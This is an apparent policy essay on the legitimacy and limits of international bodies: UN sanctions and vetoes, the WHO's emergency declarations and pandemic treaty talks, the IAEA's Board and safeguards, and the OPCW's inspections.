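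The Council cannot freeze a bank account itself. A government or the EU must first turn its order into law, which a bank then applies. The judges struck down the EU's law, so governments in Europe had to choose between a binding duty to the Council and a judgment of their own courts, which the Council could not overrule. A complaint about unfair treatment had become a gap in the sanctions, and because money moves easily, a gap in a market as large as the EU could weaken them everywhere.

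The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an ombudsperson to review requests from people who wanted to come off the al-Qaida list. From 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone took effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejected it or a member referred the matter to the full Council. The Council took Kadi off its own list in October 2012 after such a review, and petitioners have succeeded in most completed cases. But in 2013 the European judges still did not consider the ombudsperson an adequate substitute for a court.

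The change gave no additional state a seat or a vote. In Schmidt's terms, it repaired throughput legitimacy, the fairness of the procedure, and left input legitimacy unchanged. It also shows that a hearing need not delay action much, because the court allowed the freeze to come before the hearing. An emergency order to stop a dangerous experiment could work the same way, though a laboratory that wrongly lost a year of research would be harder to compensate than a man whose frozen money was returned. But the pressure to reform came from countries whose judges can defy their governments. In a state without independent courts, the same unfairness would probably have caused the Council no trouble.

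### Attempted remedies

Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. It last did so in October 2026, after China and Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), the debate makes the vetoing states explain themselves publicly but cannot override them, and the Assembly's president conceded that it was no substitute for Council action. CIVICUS describes an older effort to persuade permanent members to refrain voluntarily from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. A code of conduct on such restraint has 121 signatories, including France and Britain. Neither has cast a veto since 1989, so they give up little by signing.

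Other proposals bypass the Council. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*, Day (2024) complains that global governance produces endless coordination and small responses to the latest crisis. One idea he lists is an emergency platform that the UN Secretary-General could convene during a global shock. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for standing authority to do this automatically, without waiting for governments to negotiate during a disaster. Several governments feared for their sovereignty. In the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024, governments left out this authority, which would have saved time, and asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within his existing powers and in consultation with them.

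In *A Global Resilience Council as “UN Security Council” For Human Security Issues*, Kostakos and Gleckman propose a new body for non-military crises such as climate change and pandemics. It would bring together non-state actors and international agencies, which mostly work sector by sector. Better coordination might well help with a pandemic, because separate agencies handle health, food and trade. To issue binding orders like the Security Council's, the new body would need either a new treaty, which binds only the states that join, or an amendment to the UN Charter, which any permanent member of the Security Council could block.

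The United States has instead built a body outside the usual structure. In November 2025 the Security Council endorsed a Board of Peace to oversee the governance of Gaza for two years, with China and Russia abstaining. By its launch at Davos in January 2026, the Board had Donald Trump as chair and a draft charter with much wider aims. According to CIVICUS, Trump alone can appoint and dismiss members, set the agenda, issue resolutions and veto decisions. With one veto instead of five, the Board should rarely deadlock. Its early members included Belarus, Egypt, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, while France and Britain stayed out. Outside its Gaza mandate from the Council, the Board has no legal authority over states that decline to join.

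## The World Health Organization: expert alarms without power to compel

Governments would not give the UN Secretary-General standing authority to act in a global shock, but they have given something close to it to the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO). The Director-General can declare an international health emergency without a vote, and no government can veto the declaration, but it leads only to advice. Both the power and its limits come from the International Health Regulations, which covered 196 states when the latest version took effect, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

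### From a local outbreak to a global alarm

The process starts when health officials in the country with the outbreak assess whether an unusual event has a serious impact on health, is unexpected, could spread across borders, or might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require notification. WHO can also pick up reports from doctors or the press and ask the government to verify them, but it can't send investigators in uninvited.

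The Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines this as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General must consult the government concerned and an emergency committee, whose members he or she picks from a roster of experts. If the government denies that there is an emergency, the committee must give its opinion before the Director-General decides. If the government agrees, the committee's main role is to advise on what to recommend. The committee only advises in either case, and in July 2022 the current Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox an emergency although nine of its 15 members opposed this.

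After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on airport screening, which lapse after three months unless renewed. The Regulations define them as "non-binding advice". A state that goes further and turns travellers away must send WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours, but WHO can't penalise it for giving poor reasons or none.

Governments are legally required to report outbreaks to the WHO, but they can ignore its advice on how to treat a country that has reported one. A government that reports an outbreak quickly and honestly may therefore lose tourists and exports.

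### Silence as consent

Under WHO's constitution, the World Health Assembly, where each member has one vote, can adopt regulations on a few subjects. These bind every member that doesn't object in time, whereas most treaties bind only the states that ratify them. On 19 September 2024, WHO formally notified states of amendments the Assembly had adopted that June. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or enter reservations, and the amendments came into force two months later. Four states had rejected an earlier change that shortened these periods, so the old periods still applied to them and they had until March 2026 to object.

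Under the opt-out rule, a new text binds governments that do nothing. Suppose that 30% of governments favour an amendment enough to push it through their parliaments, 10% oppose it enough to opt out, and the rest do nothing. Ratification would bind 30% of them, while the opt-out rule would bind 90%. Governments accepted this rule in 1946 for technical matters such as quarantine, probably in part because the Regulations require little of them.

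However, silence is a weaker form of consent than a signature. Buchanan and Keohane wanted the ongoing consent of democracies, and it is doubtful that a parliament has consented to an amendment it never debated. Austria lodged a precautionary objection in 2025 because its parliament needed more time.

### Four alarms

The time between the first official report or laboratory confirmation and WHO's alarm has varied enormously.

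| Outbreak | Report or confirmation | WHO's alarm | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 11 February 2003 | Global alert, 12 March 2003 | 29 |
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | Emergency, 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | Emergency, 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | Emergency, 30 January 2020 | 30 |

WHO used the most power in 2003, when its mandate was weakest. The Regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report SARS, a new and deadly form of pneumonia. In April, under Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland, WHO advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and later to Beijing and Toronto, although nothing in the Regulations provided for such advice. Brundtland also publicly criticised China for not letting WHO help sooner. On 20 April China's leaders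 removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count of cases jumped from 37 to 339. WHO does not deserve all the credit, because a Beijing army surgeon had already told the press that the official figures were false.

China changed its policy, and Canada protested most strongly. WHO withdrew its travel advice on Toronto within a week, and in May the city found a new cluster of cases in its hospitals. *Learning from SARS* (2003), the report of Canada's official inquiry under David Naylor, called for international agreement on how to issue travel advice. The outbreak was over by July, after 774 deaths.

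In 2009 WHO used its new Regulations within a week of the first report of H1N1, a new influenza virus. The trouble came from the numbered pandemic phases in WHO's separate guidance. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so when WHO announced that phase on 11 June, a statement with no legal force of its own set off purchases worth billions. The virus turned out milder than experts had feared, and France cancelled 50 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered.

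Critics then asked who had advised WHO, which kept the committee members' names secret until the emergency ended in August 2010 to shield them from lobbying. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that experts who helped write WHO's earlier influenza guidance had taken money from makers of antivirals and vaccines. An official review committee under Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing and that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on decisions. It faulted WHO for the secrecy, for describing pandemics inconsistently, and for basing its pandemic phases on a virus's spread without regard to its severity. In Schmidt's terms this was a failure of throughput, because outsiders could not check the experts' judgments during the emergency, even though those judgments may well have been honest.

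During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, critics made the opposite complaint, that WHO acted too slowly. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, called the outbreak in Guinea unprecedented on 31 March and out of control in June. WHO declared an emergency in August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. In an internal memo from June, which the Associated Press later obtained, WHO staff warned that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act.

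WHO's structure made the delay worse. The governments in each of its six regions elect a regional director, who in practice has a large say over country staff. In 2014 warnings had to pass through country offices that worked closely with the governments concerned, and then through a regional office that answered to those governments. These layers weakened the alarm, much as headquarters had weakened Dallaire's cable from Rwanda. In 2015 an assessment panel under Barbara Stocking concluded that WHO lacked the capacity and the culture for emergency work. The panel also found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not asked for. It proposed an intermediate level of alert so that WHO could raise concern without declaring a full emergency.

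WHO had no such intermediate level in January 2020. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly over COVID-19, and Tedros did not declare an emergency until 30 January. By then the confirmed count had risen from under 600 to more than 7,800, partly because China was testing more. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response judged in 2021 that he could have declared it on 22 January. But it criticized governments more harshly, calling February 2020 a lost month in which many countries waited to see what would happen. By that account, an extra week of warning would have helped only states that were ready to act on it.

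President Donald Trump accused WHO of deferring to China and began withdrawing the United States from it in July 2020. Joe Biden reversed the decision on taking office. WHO had indeed praised China's openness in public while its staff complained in private that China was slow to share data. WHO had no power to demand the data, so it could do little except flatter China to get it.

### Do emergencies leave a body stronger?

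In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues that international bodies are tempted in a crisis to take powers their rules don't give them, at the expense of states or individuals. Afterwards, people argue about whether the power was proportionate, meaning that the danger required it and it did not harm those affected too much. If its defenders win the argument, states write the power into the permanent rules, which he calls a ratchet. If its critics win, states or courts roll it back, as European judges did with the Security Council's asset freezes in the Kadi cases. He treats the WHO's response to SARS as a ratchet and its response to H1N1 as a rollback.

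SARS fits the idea of a "ratchet" fairly well. In 2005 the Assembly adopted Regulations that let WHO use unofficial reports, declare emergencies and issue travel advice, roughly what Brundtland had done without permission. But states had been revising the Regulations since 1995, and WHO had tracked outbreaks through unofficial reports for years before SARS. The new text also both made Brundtland's powers permanent and limited them with an expert committee, consultation with the affected state and an expiry date, so "ratchet" describes only half of what happened.

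H1N1 fits less well because the Regulations already authorised the declaration, so WHO gained little new power beyond discretion over phases and over whom to consult in secret. States didn't remove any of its formal powers afterwards. WHO began to publish the names of committee members at the start of an emergency, and in its 2013 guidance it told governments to rely on their own risk assessments instead of its phases. That reduced WHO's influence, which is a kind of rollback. Memories of 2009 may also have made its leaders slower to declare an emergency in 2014, although budget cuts and fear of offending governments would explain the delay too.

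Luck may explain some of the pattern. SARS killed about one in ten of the people known to have it and then disappeared, which made bold measures look wise. H1N1 killed a far smaller share, so similar measures looked like panic. Kreuder-Sonnen's theory gives most weight to how well each side argues, but two cases are too few to separate that from the behaviour of the virus.

COVID-19 is a weak test of the theory because WHO took on so little power. Clark's panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments granted neither. The reviews had also asked for earlier warnings, but states turned down an "early action alert" for events short of an emergency, similar to what Stocking's panel had proposed. They instead added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that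 is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial disruption.

### Objectors and the American exit

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, notes that a few other countries also rejected them. Italy and Israel were among them. Canada stayed out at first but later accepted, and the amendments took effect there on 19 May 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

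American officials presented the rejection as a defence of sovereignty and personal liberty. Yet the amended text still calls WHO's recommendations non-binding and affirms each state's right to make its own health laws. People believed WHO was seizing strong powers even though its powers were weak, so keeping a body weak is an unreliable way to keep it trusted.

Trump, back in office, gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and by the American account the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when Congress approved membership in 1948 it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country paid its dues. Argentina also announced that it would leave. The United States had been WHO's largest funder. For 2026 and 2027 the Assembly approved a base budget of $4.2 billion, down from the $5.3 billion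 first proposed, and the remaining members agreed to raise their fees by 20%, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). A government that leaves loses its vote in Geneva, but it can ignore WHO's advice whether or not it is a member.

### A fast alarm in 2026

On 15 May 2026 laboratories confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease with no licensed vaccine or treatment, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Tedros declared an emergency two days later. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in the Congolese province of Ituri and two confirmed cases in Uganda, and judged that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. Tedros had consulted both governments but had not yet convened the emergency committee. Anderson (2026) reported in *WHO* that no emergency had been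 declared before the committee met until then. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

The quick declaration did not contain the outbreak. WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces by 17 November. The declaration came two days after confirmation, but the virus had probably been spreading unnoticed for a couple of months before that, according to a WHO officer cited by Anderson. Ituri was at war, the usual test kits were designed for another strain, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa for the right test. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, complained that WHO had been "a little late". Tedros replied that WHO supports a country's own work and does not replace it. Uganda, which had a functioning health system and far fewer cases, had stopped transmission by late summer.

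In the declaration, WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because people would then use unmonitored crossings. By the end of the month, the United States, Canada and the Bahamas had barred many travellers from the region, as Bizcommunity's *Countries tighten travel measures following Ebola outbreak* reported. The European Union followed WHO's advice more closely and decided against even entry screening. Uganda called the entry bans unfair, according to The Standard's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions*, but it had closed its own border with the Congo on 27 May, except to food, cargo and response teams.

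In June Tedros asked governments to reconsider their travel restrictions because Uganda was reporting openly, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). His argument also applied to future outbreaks, since a health minister who has seen honest reporting lead to a travel ban may wait a week to be sure before reporting an outbreak. A binding rule against unjustified bans would remove some of that fear, but governments facing frightened voters would be the ones to break it, and WHO could not enforce it.

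### The Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments also spent more than three years negotiating a new treaty. In May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. The agreement states that it gives WHO no power to order travel bans, vaccine mandates or changes to national law.

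Negotiators got that far by postponing the hardest subject, which is how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. An annex still has to settle this. Under the agreement, manufacturers that take part would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, tests and drugs as they produce them during a pandemic. The annex has to define which manufacturers take part and what they sign. The agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is adopted, and 60 states must then ratify it before it takes effect.

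The annex was due in May 2026, but the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027, or to a special session in 2026 if negotiators finished early, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). A November round ended without a text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 Assembly as the target. More rounds will run from January to March. Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* reported Clark's estimate in May that the treaty was still two to three years from taking effect, so it may not bind anyone until 2028 or 2029.

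One reading is that governments are wasting time they may not have. COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to WHO figures in Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021, from four centuries of epidemics, that the chance of a pandemic on that scale is about 2% a year. At that rate, such pandemics would kill an average of 400,000 people a year. If even a modest annex would prevent 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20,000 more deaths on average. Clark warned that agreement gets harder the longer the talks last.

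The other reading is that the delay is necessary to win poorer states' consent. These states expect to supply many of the samples, and they waited longest for vaccines during COVID-19. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, reports what they asked for in May. India and Pakistan wanted standard, binding contracts for anyone who uses the material. Bangladesh wanted users to register, so that countries could trace who had used their data. Namibia objected to a text in which sharing pathogens is mandatory but sharing vaccines is optional, saying "we will have written inequity into international law with our own hands". European governments have answered that compulsory sharing could discourage research and development.

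Poorer states have refused to share virus samples before. Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007, complaining that companies abroad used them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later the World Health Assembly adopted a framework for pandemic influenza under which manufacturers sign contracts promising WHO vaccines or other help in exchange for samples. A treaty that ignored this grievance might take effect sooner but then fail if a laboratory refused to send samples.

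Whether to wait for a stronger annex depends on how much better the later text would be. Suppose a weak annex would prevent 5% of pandemic deaths and a binding one 10%. If negotiating the binding version took an extra year, it would make up for the deaths caused by the delay after one year in force. If it would prevent only 6%, that would take five years, and if the extra talks changed nothing, those deaths would never be offset. South Africa's delegate went further than this calculation supports, telling the Assembly that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex" because it "locks in failure". The delegate had a point about amendments, since states that have what they want from a treaty seldom reopen it.

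The sides don't line up quite as this suggests, though. In May the African states, Brazil and Botswana hoped to finish in 2026, while the European Union expected to need until 2027. Strong terms help only if the countries that make vaccines accept them. The treaty could come into force with sixty ratifications, none of them from a large manufacturing country, and WHO would then have a right to a fifth of a very small supply. The United States, which has a large drug industry, took no part in the final treaty talks and is now outside WHO.

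## The IAEA: expert inspectors under a board of governments

The IAEA's inspectors have technical training and get much closer to the hazard than WHO's staff, who have to wait for an invitation. Governments make the agency's decisions but cannot enforce them. WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency alone, whereas the IAEA's Director General can only report a suspected breach to a board of governments, which decides whether a breach has occurred.

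### Thirty-five governments and their staff

The IAEA began work in 1957 and has about 180 members. All of them meet once a year in the General Conference, which approves the budget and makes recommendations. Most of the power lies with the Board of Governors, where 35 governments have one vote each.

Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out two ways to fill seats on the Board. The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then adds the most advanced member from any of the eight world regions not represented among the ten. This fills 13 seats, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, for example, and the Far East gets one. Elected members can't stand again for the following term.

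The Board can find a state in breach of its obligations by a simple majority of the members present and voting, though many websites wrongly state that this takes two thirds. Only the budget, and any other subjects the Board chooses to add, need a two-thirds majority. Abstentions don't count, and no state has a veto. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to order Iran to account for its enriched uranium, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and either of them could have blocked the same text in the Security Council.

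By Shapley and Shubik's measure, the Security Council's five permanent members hold about 98% of its voting power. Every vote on the IAEA's Board has the same weight, so its 13 designated members hold 13/35, or 37%, of the voting power.

Under Article VII, the Director General and staff may not seek or take instructions from anyone outside the IAEA, and every member promises not to try to influence them. But the same article has the Board appoint the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and gives the Board authority and control over him. The inspectors are therefore independent of each government but not of the governments acting together. They report what a sample contains, and the Board decides whether it amounts to a breach.

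### From a suspicion to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C, inspectors report violations to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a breach has occurred, it must call on the state to correct it immediately, and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board doesn't need proof that anyone is building a bomb. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it can also report a state if inspectors cannot verify that no material has gone missing.

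If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board can reduce or suspend the help that the state receives from the IAEA or its members. It can also call for the return of materials and equipment they have supplied. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

These penalties might worry a country that relies on the IAEA to run a research reactor, but they would hardly deter a government already spending billions on a secret weapons programme. Only the Security Council can order trade sanctions or authorise force, and there the veto applies again. Russia and China can therefore block a case at the Council after failing to stop it at the Board.

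In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert, and the following April the United States told the IAEA that it had been a nuclear reactor. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, after clearing it. In May 2011 the Director General reported that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance that June by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half the members voted for the finding. Russia and China voted against it. The Security Council discussed the matter but took no action.

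The case stayed open until after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. In September 2026 the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the questions from Assad's time had been settled thanks to Syria's openness, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026). The Board had made its finding 15 years earlier, but it took a new government in Damascus to resolve the case.

The Board can also decide not to find a breach. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance and did not refer the case to the Security Council. It had reasons to be lenient, since the quantities were tiny and South Korea had come forward itself. But Article XII.C makes no exception for small breaches, and Iran's diplomats complained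 that an American ally had been treated too lightly. Inspectors have no special authority to decide how serious a breach is, because that is partly a political judgement and not something a laboratory can measure, as it can the level of enrichment.

### What the inspectors may see, and what Iraq hid

The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only where safeguards already apply. A state accepts inspection by signing a safeguards agreement, which is separate from IAEA membership. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every party without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive agreement, which covers all its nuclear material.

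Under such an agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and inspectors check both. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, lists three kinds of inspection in its guide *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*. Routine inspections verify the state's regular declarations, ad hoc inspections verify its first declaration and any changes since, and special inspections are used when the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate. The IAEA also uses cameras and seals to monitor plants between visits.

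The basic method is bookkeeping. Inspectors take the opening stock of nuclear material, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the closing stock. The difference, which the IAEA calls "material unaccounted for", would be zero if nothing were missing and every measurement were exact, but no measurement is. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may handle eight tonnes of it a year, so a measurement error of 1% makes the annual accounts uncertain by about 80 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so annual accounts alone couldn't rule out the loss of enough plutonium for ten bombs. Monthly stocktakes reduce the uncertainty in each month's accounts to about seven kilograms, and cameras and seals make it harder to remove material without a record.

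These safeguards can work perfectly and still miss a plant that the state never declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. During the 1980s, inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings, and the IAEA had no information of its own that would have given it reason to ask for access.

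After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and gave IAEA inspectors the right to go anywhere. That June, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Within months the inspectors had uncovered a programme that employed thousands of people and might have produced a bomb within a few years. In July the Board found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding. But the inspectors had help from a defector and foreign intelligence, and they were working in a country that had just lost a war, conditions that no ordinary safeguards agreement provides.

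As a first remedy, the Board reaffirmed in 1992 the IAEA's right to carry out special inspections at undeclared sites. The IAEA tried to use that right in North Korea the next year, after its laboratories found that plutonium samples did not match the government's declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the country to the Security Council, but inspectors never gained access to the two sites they had asked to visit.

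The longer-term remedy was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can take environmental samples, in which a few particles of dust may reveal enrichment. They also gain "complementary access", within 24 hours and sometimes within two, to places the ordinary agreement does not cover, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. They used this access 183 times in 2018, out of 3,011 verification visits.

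But the Protocol is voluntary. In a state that hasn't adopted it, the IAEA can conclude only that the material it knows about has stayed in peaceful use. It could have reached the same conclusion about Iraq in 1989, when Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons program.

### Unequal duties, unequal seats

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that have a veto on the Security Council, and does not require them to accept safeguards. Each has a voluntary agreement that covers only selected plants and lets it withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items. The most intrusive inspections therefore take place in countries that have no nuclear weapons.

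There is some logic in this, because safeguards exist to stop states from getting the bomb and these eight already have it. But in the NPT the five nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and other members think they have broken that promise. The arrangement has trouble meeting Buchanan and Keohane's standard of integrity, that an institution's conduct should match its declared goals. The fault is mostly the treaty's rather than the IAEA's, but it makes the inspectors' work harder. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out new safeguards commitments until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. Egypt has long declined the Additional Protocol while Israel remains outside the NPT. Some governments may use unfairness as an excuse to avoid inspection, but equal duties would weaken that excuse.

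The Board has a similar problem. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the Board's seats, recounts how India warned in 1956 that domination by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India then got a designated seat itself, as the most advanced state in its region. Iran has complained since 2015 of "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". The description is fair because the outgoing Board chooses the designated members of the next one. About 155 states share the 22 elected seats, not counting the 13 designated members and 12 states that can't stand for election, so each would sit for an average of two years in every 14.

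Seats for advanced states have a justification, since these governments supply much of the expertise and money, and the IAEA would achieve little if they ignored it. But the seats are allocated by technology, regardless of conduct. The EU (2026) told the Board in June that it was unacceptable for Russia to sit as a designated member while violating another member's territory, though it acknowledged that the designation followed the Statute. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022.

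In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. It is still not in force because two thirds of all members must first accept it. The IAEA's legal office points out that the number required rises whenever a new state joins. Mayhew found 68 acceptances in 2025, against the 120 needed. Acceptances grew by one a year between 2017 and 2025, while the number required grew by an average of 1.3 a year between 2007 and 2025. Even if no more states joined, the 52 missing acceptances would take about half a century at one a year.

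The amendment also needs a list that assigns every member to a region, and both the Board and the General Conference must approve the list by a 90% majority. No such list exists, partly because of disputes over where states such as Israel belong. The regional groups choose their own members, and the 12 states that belong to no group cannot stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent three decades trying to join a group. The Far East group admitted it only after Kazakhstan threatened to contest the group's seat at the 2025 General Conference.

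Giving every state a say also creates difficulties. According to Russia's mission in Vienna, cited in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), the General Conference adopted none of its five usual resolutions in September 2026. The smaller Board voted that month to report Iran to the Security Council.

### What inspection achieves

The IAEA's latest safeguards report covers 2025, when the agency carried out checks in 190 states. It reached at least some conclusion for 179 of them, according to Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, but what it could conclude varied widely.

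| Type of state | Number | The IAEA's conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| The same agreements, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement without the Protocol | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Outdated agreement for states with little or no nuclear material | 11 | None |
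| Iran | 1 | None for declared material at several plants |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected plants stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as agreed |

Only 75 states, or about 40%, received the full assurance that the Additional Protocol was designed to provide. The 63 below them are not under suspicion, since the evaluation takes years and must cover a country's whole nuclear industry. The 11 with the outdated agreement are a smaller worry, and their number has fallen from 15 a year earlier, according to the IAEA. North Korea doesn't appear in the table because it expelled the last inspectors in 2009 and they haven't been back.

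In 2025 inspectors made nearly 3,000 verification visits, collected nearly 1,000 samples, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of visits is about the same as in 2018, but the number of sites has risen from 1,314 to more than 1,400.

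The IAEA is also short of money. According to the EU, members still owed €124.2 million in 2026, nearly a third of what the IAEA had asked them for in 2025, and more than half had not yet paid. In June Grossi warned that the IAEA could pay for its operations only until mid-August. John Tilemann and John Carlson, two former officials, write in The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) that the United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the budget and increasingly pay late. The only penalty is the loss of a vote once a member owes two years' contributions. Although neither country has a veto on the Board, either could halt much of the IAEA's work by withholding payment, well before it lost its vote.

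It is harder to tell how many bombs the IAEA has prevented. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American alliances, the cost of a programme and lack of interest explain part of the difference. Inspection probably also helps by raising the chance of being caught. If a secret programme took five years and had a 20% chance of discovery each year, it would have a 67% chance of discovery before it finished (1 − 0.8^5), which might deter a government that fears sanctions or an air strike.

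Most known failures are of two kinds. In Iraq, Libya and Syria, states that had signed comprehensive agreements secretly built or bought equipment, and inspectors missed it until someone else directed them to it or, in Libya's case, the government confessed in 2003. In North Korea, inspectors found a discrepancy in 1992, but governments could not agree on a response that worked, and the country tested a bomb in 2006. The case of Iran, where inspectors have lost track of the enriched uranium since the 2025 war, has elements of both.

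The IAEA has also reached correct conclusions that powerful governments disputed. After South Africa disclosed in March 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, inspectors checked its account against years of production records and judged it credible. In March 2003 Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later and found no such programme either. Independent staff had produced an accurate report, but they could not make governments that disagreed act on it.

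### The chemical inspectors who may name the attacker

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has a simpler claim to fairness. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which it has overseen since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all members and required those with stockpiles, including the United States and Russia, to destroy them.

The OPCW also has stronger inspection rights. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which can begin within 12 hours of notification, according to Wasil (2024) in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. Yet no member has ever requested one, perhaps because each fears a request in return.

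For years the OPCW's experts could establish that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria but had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the Security Council created a separate team, jointly with the OPCW, to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

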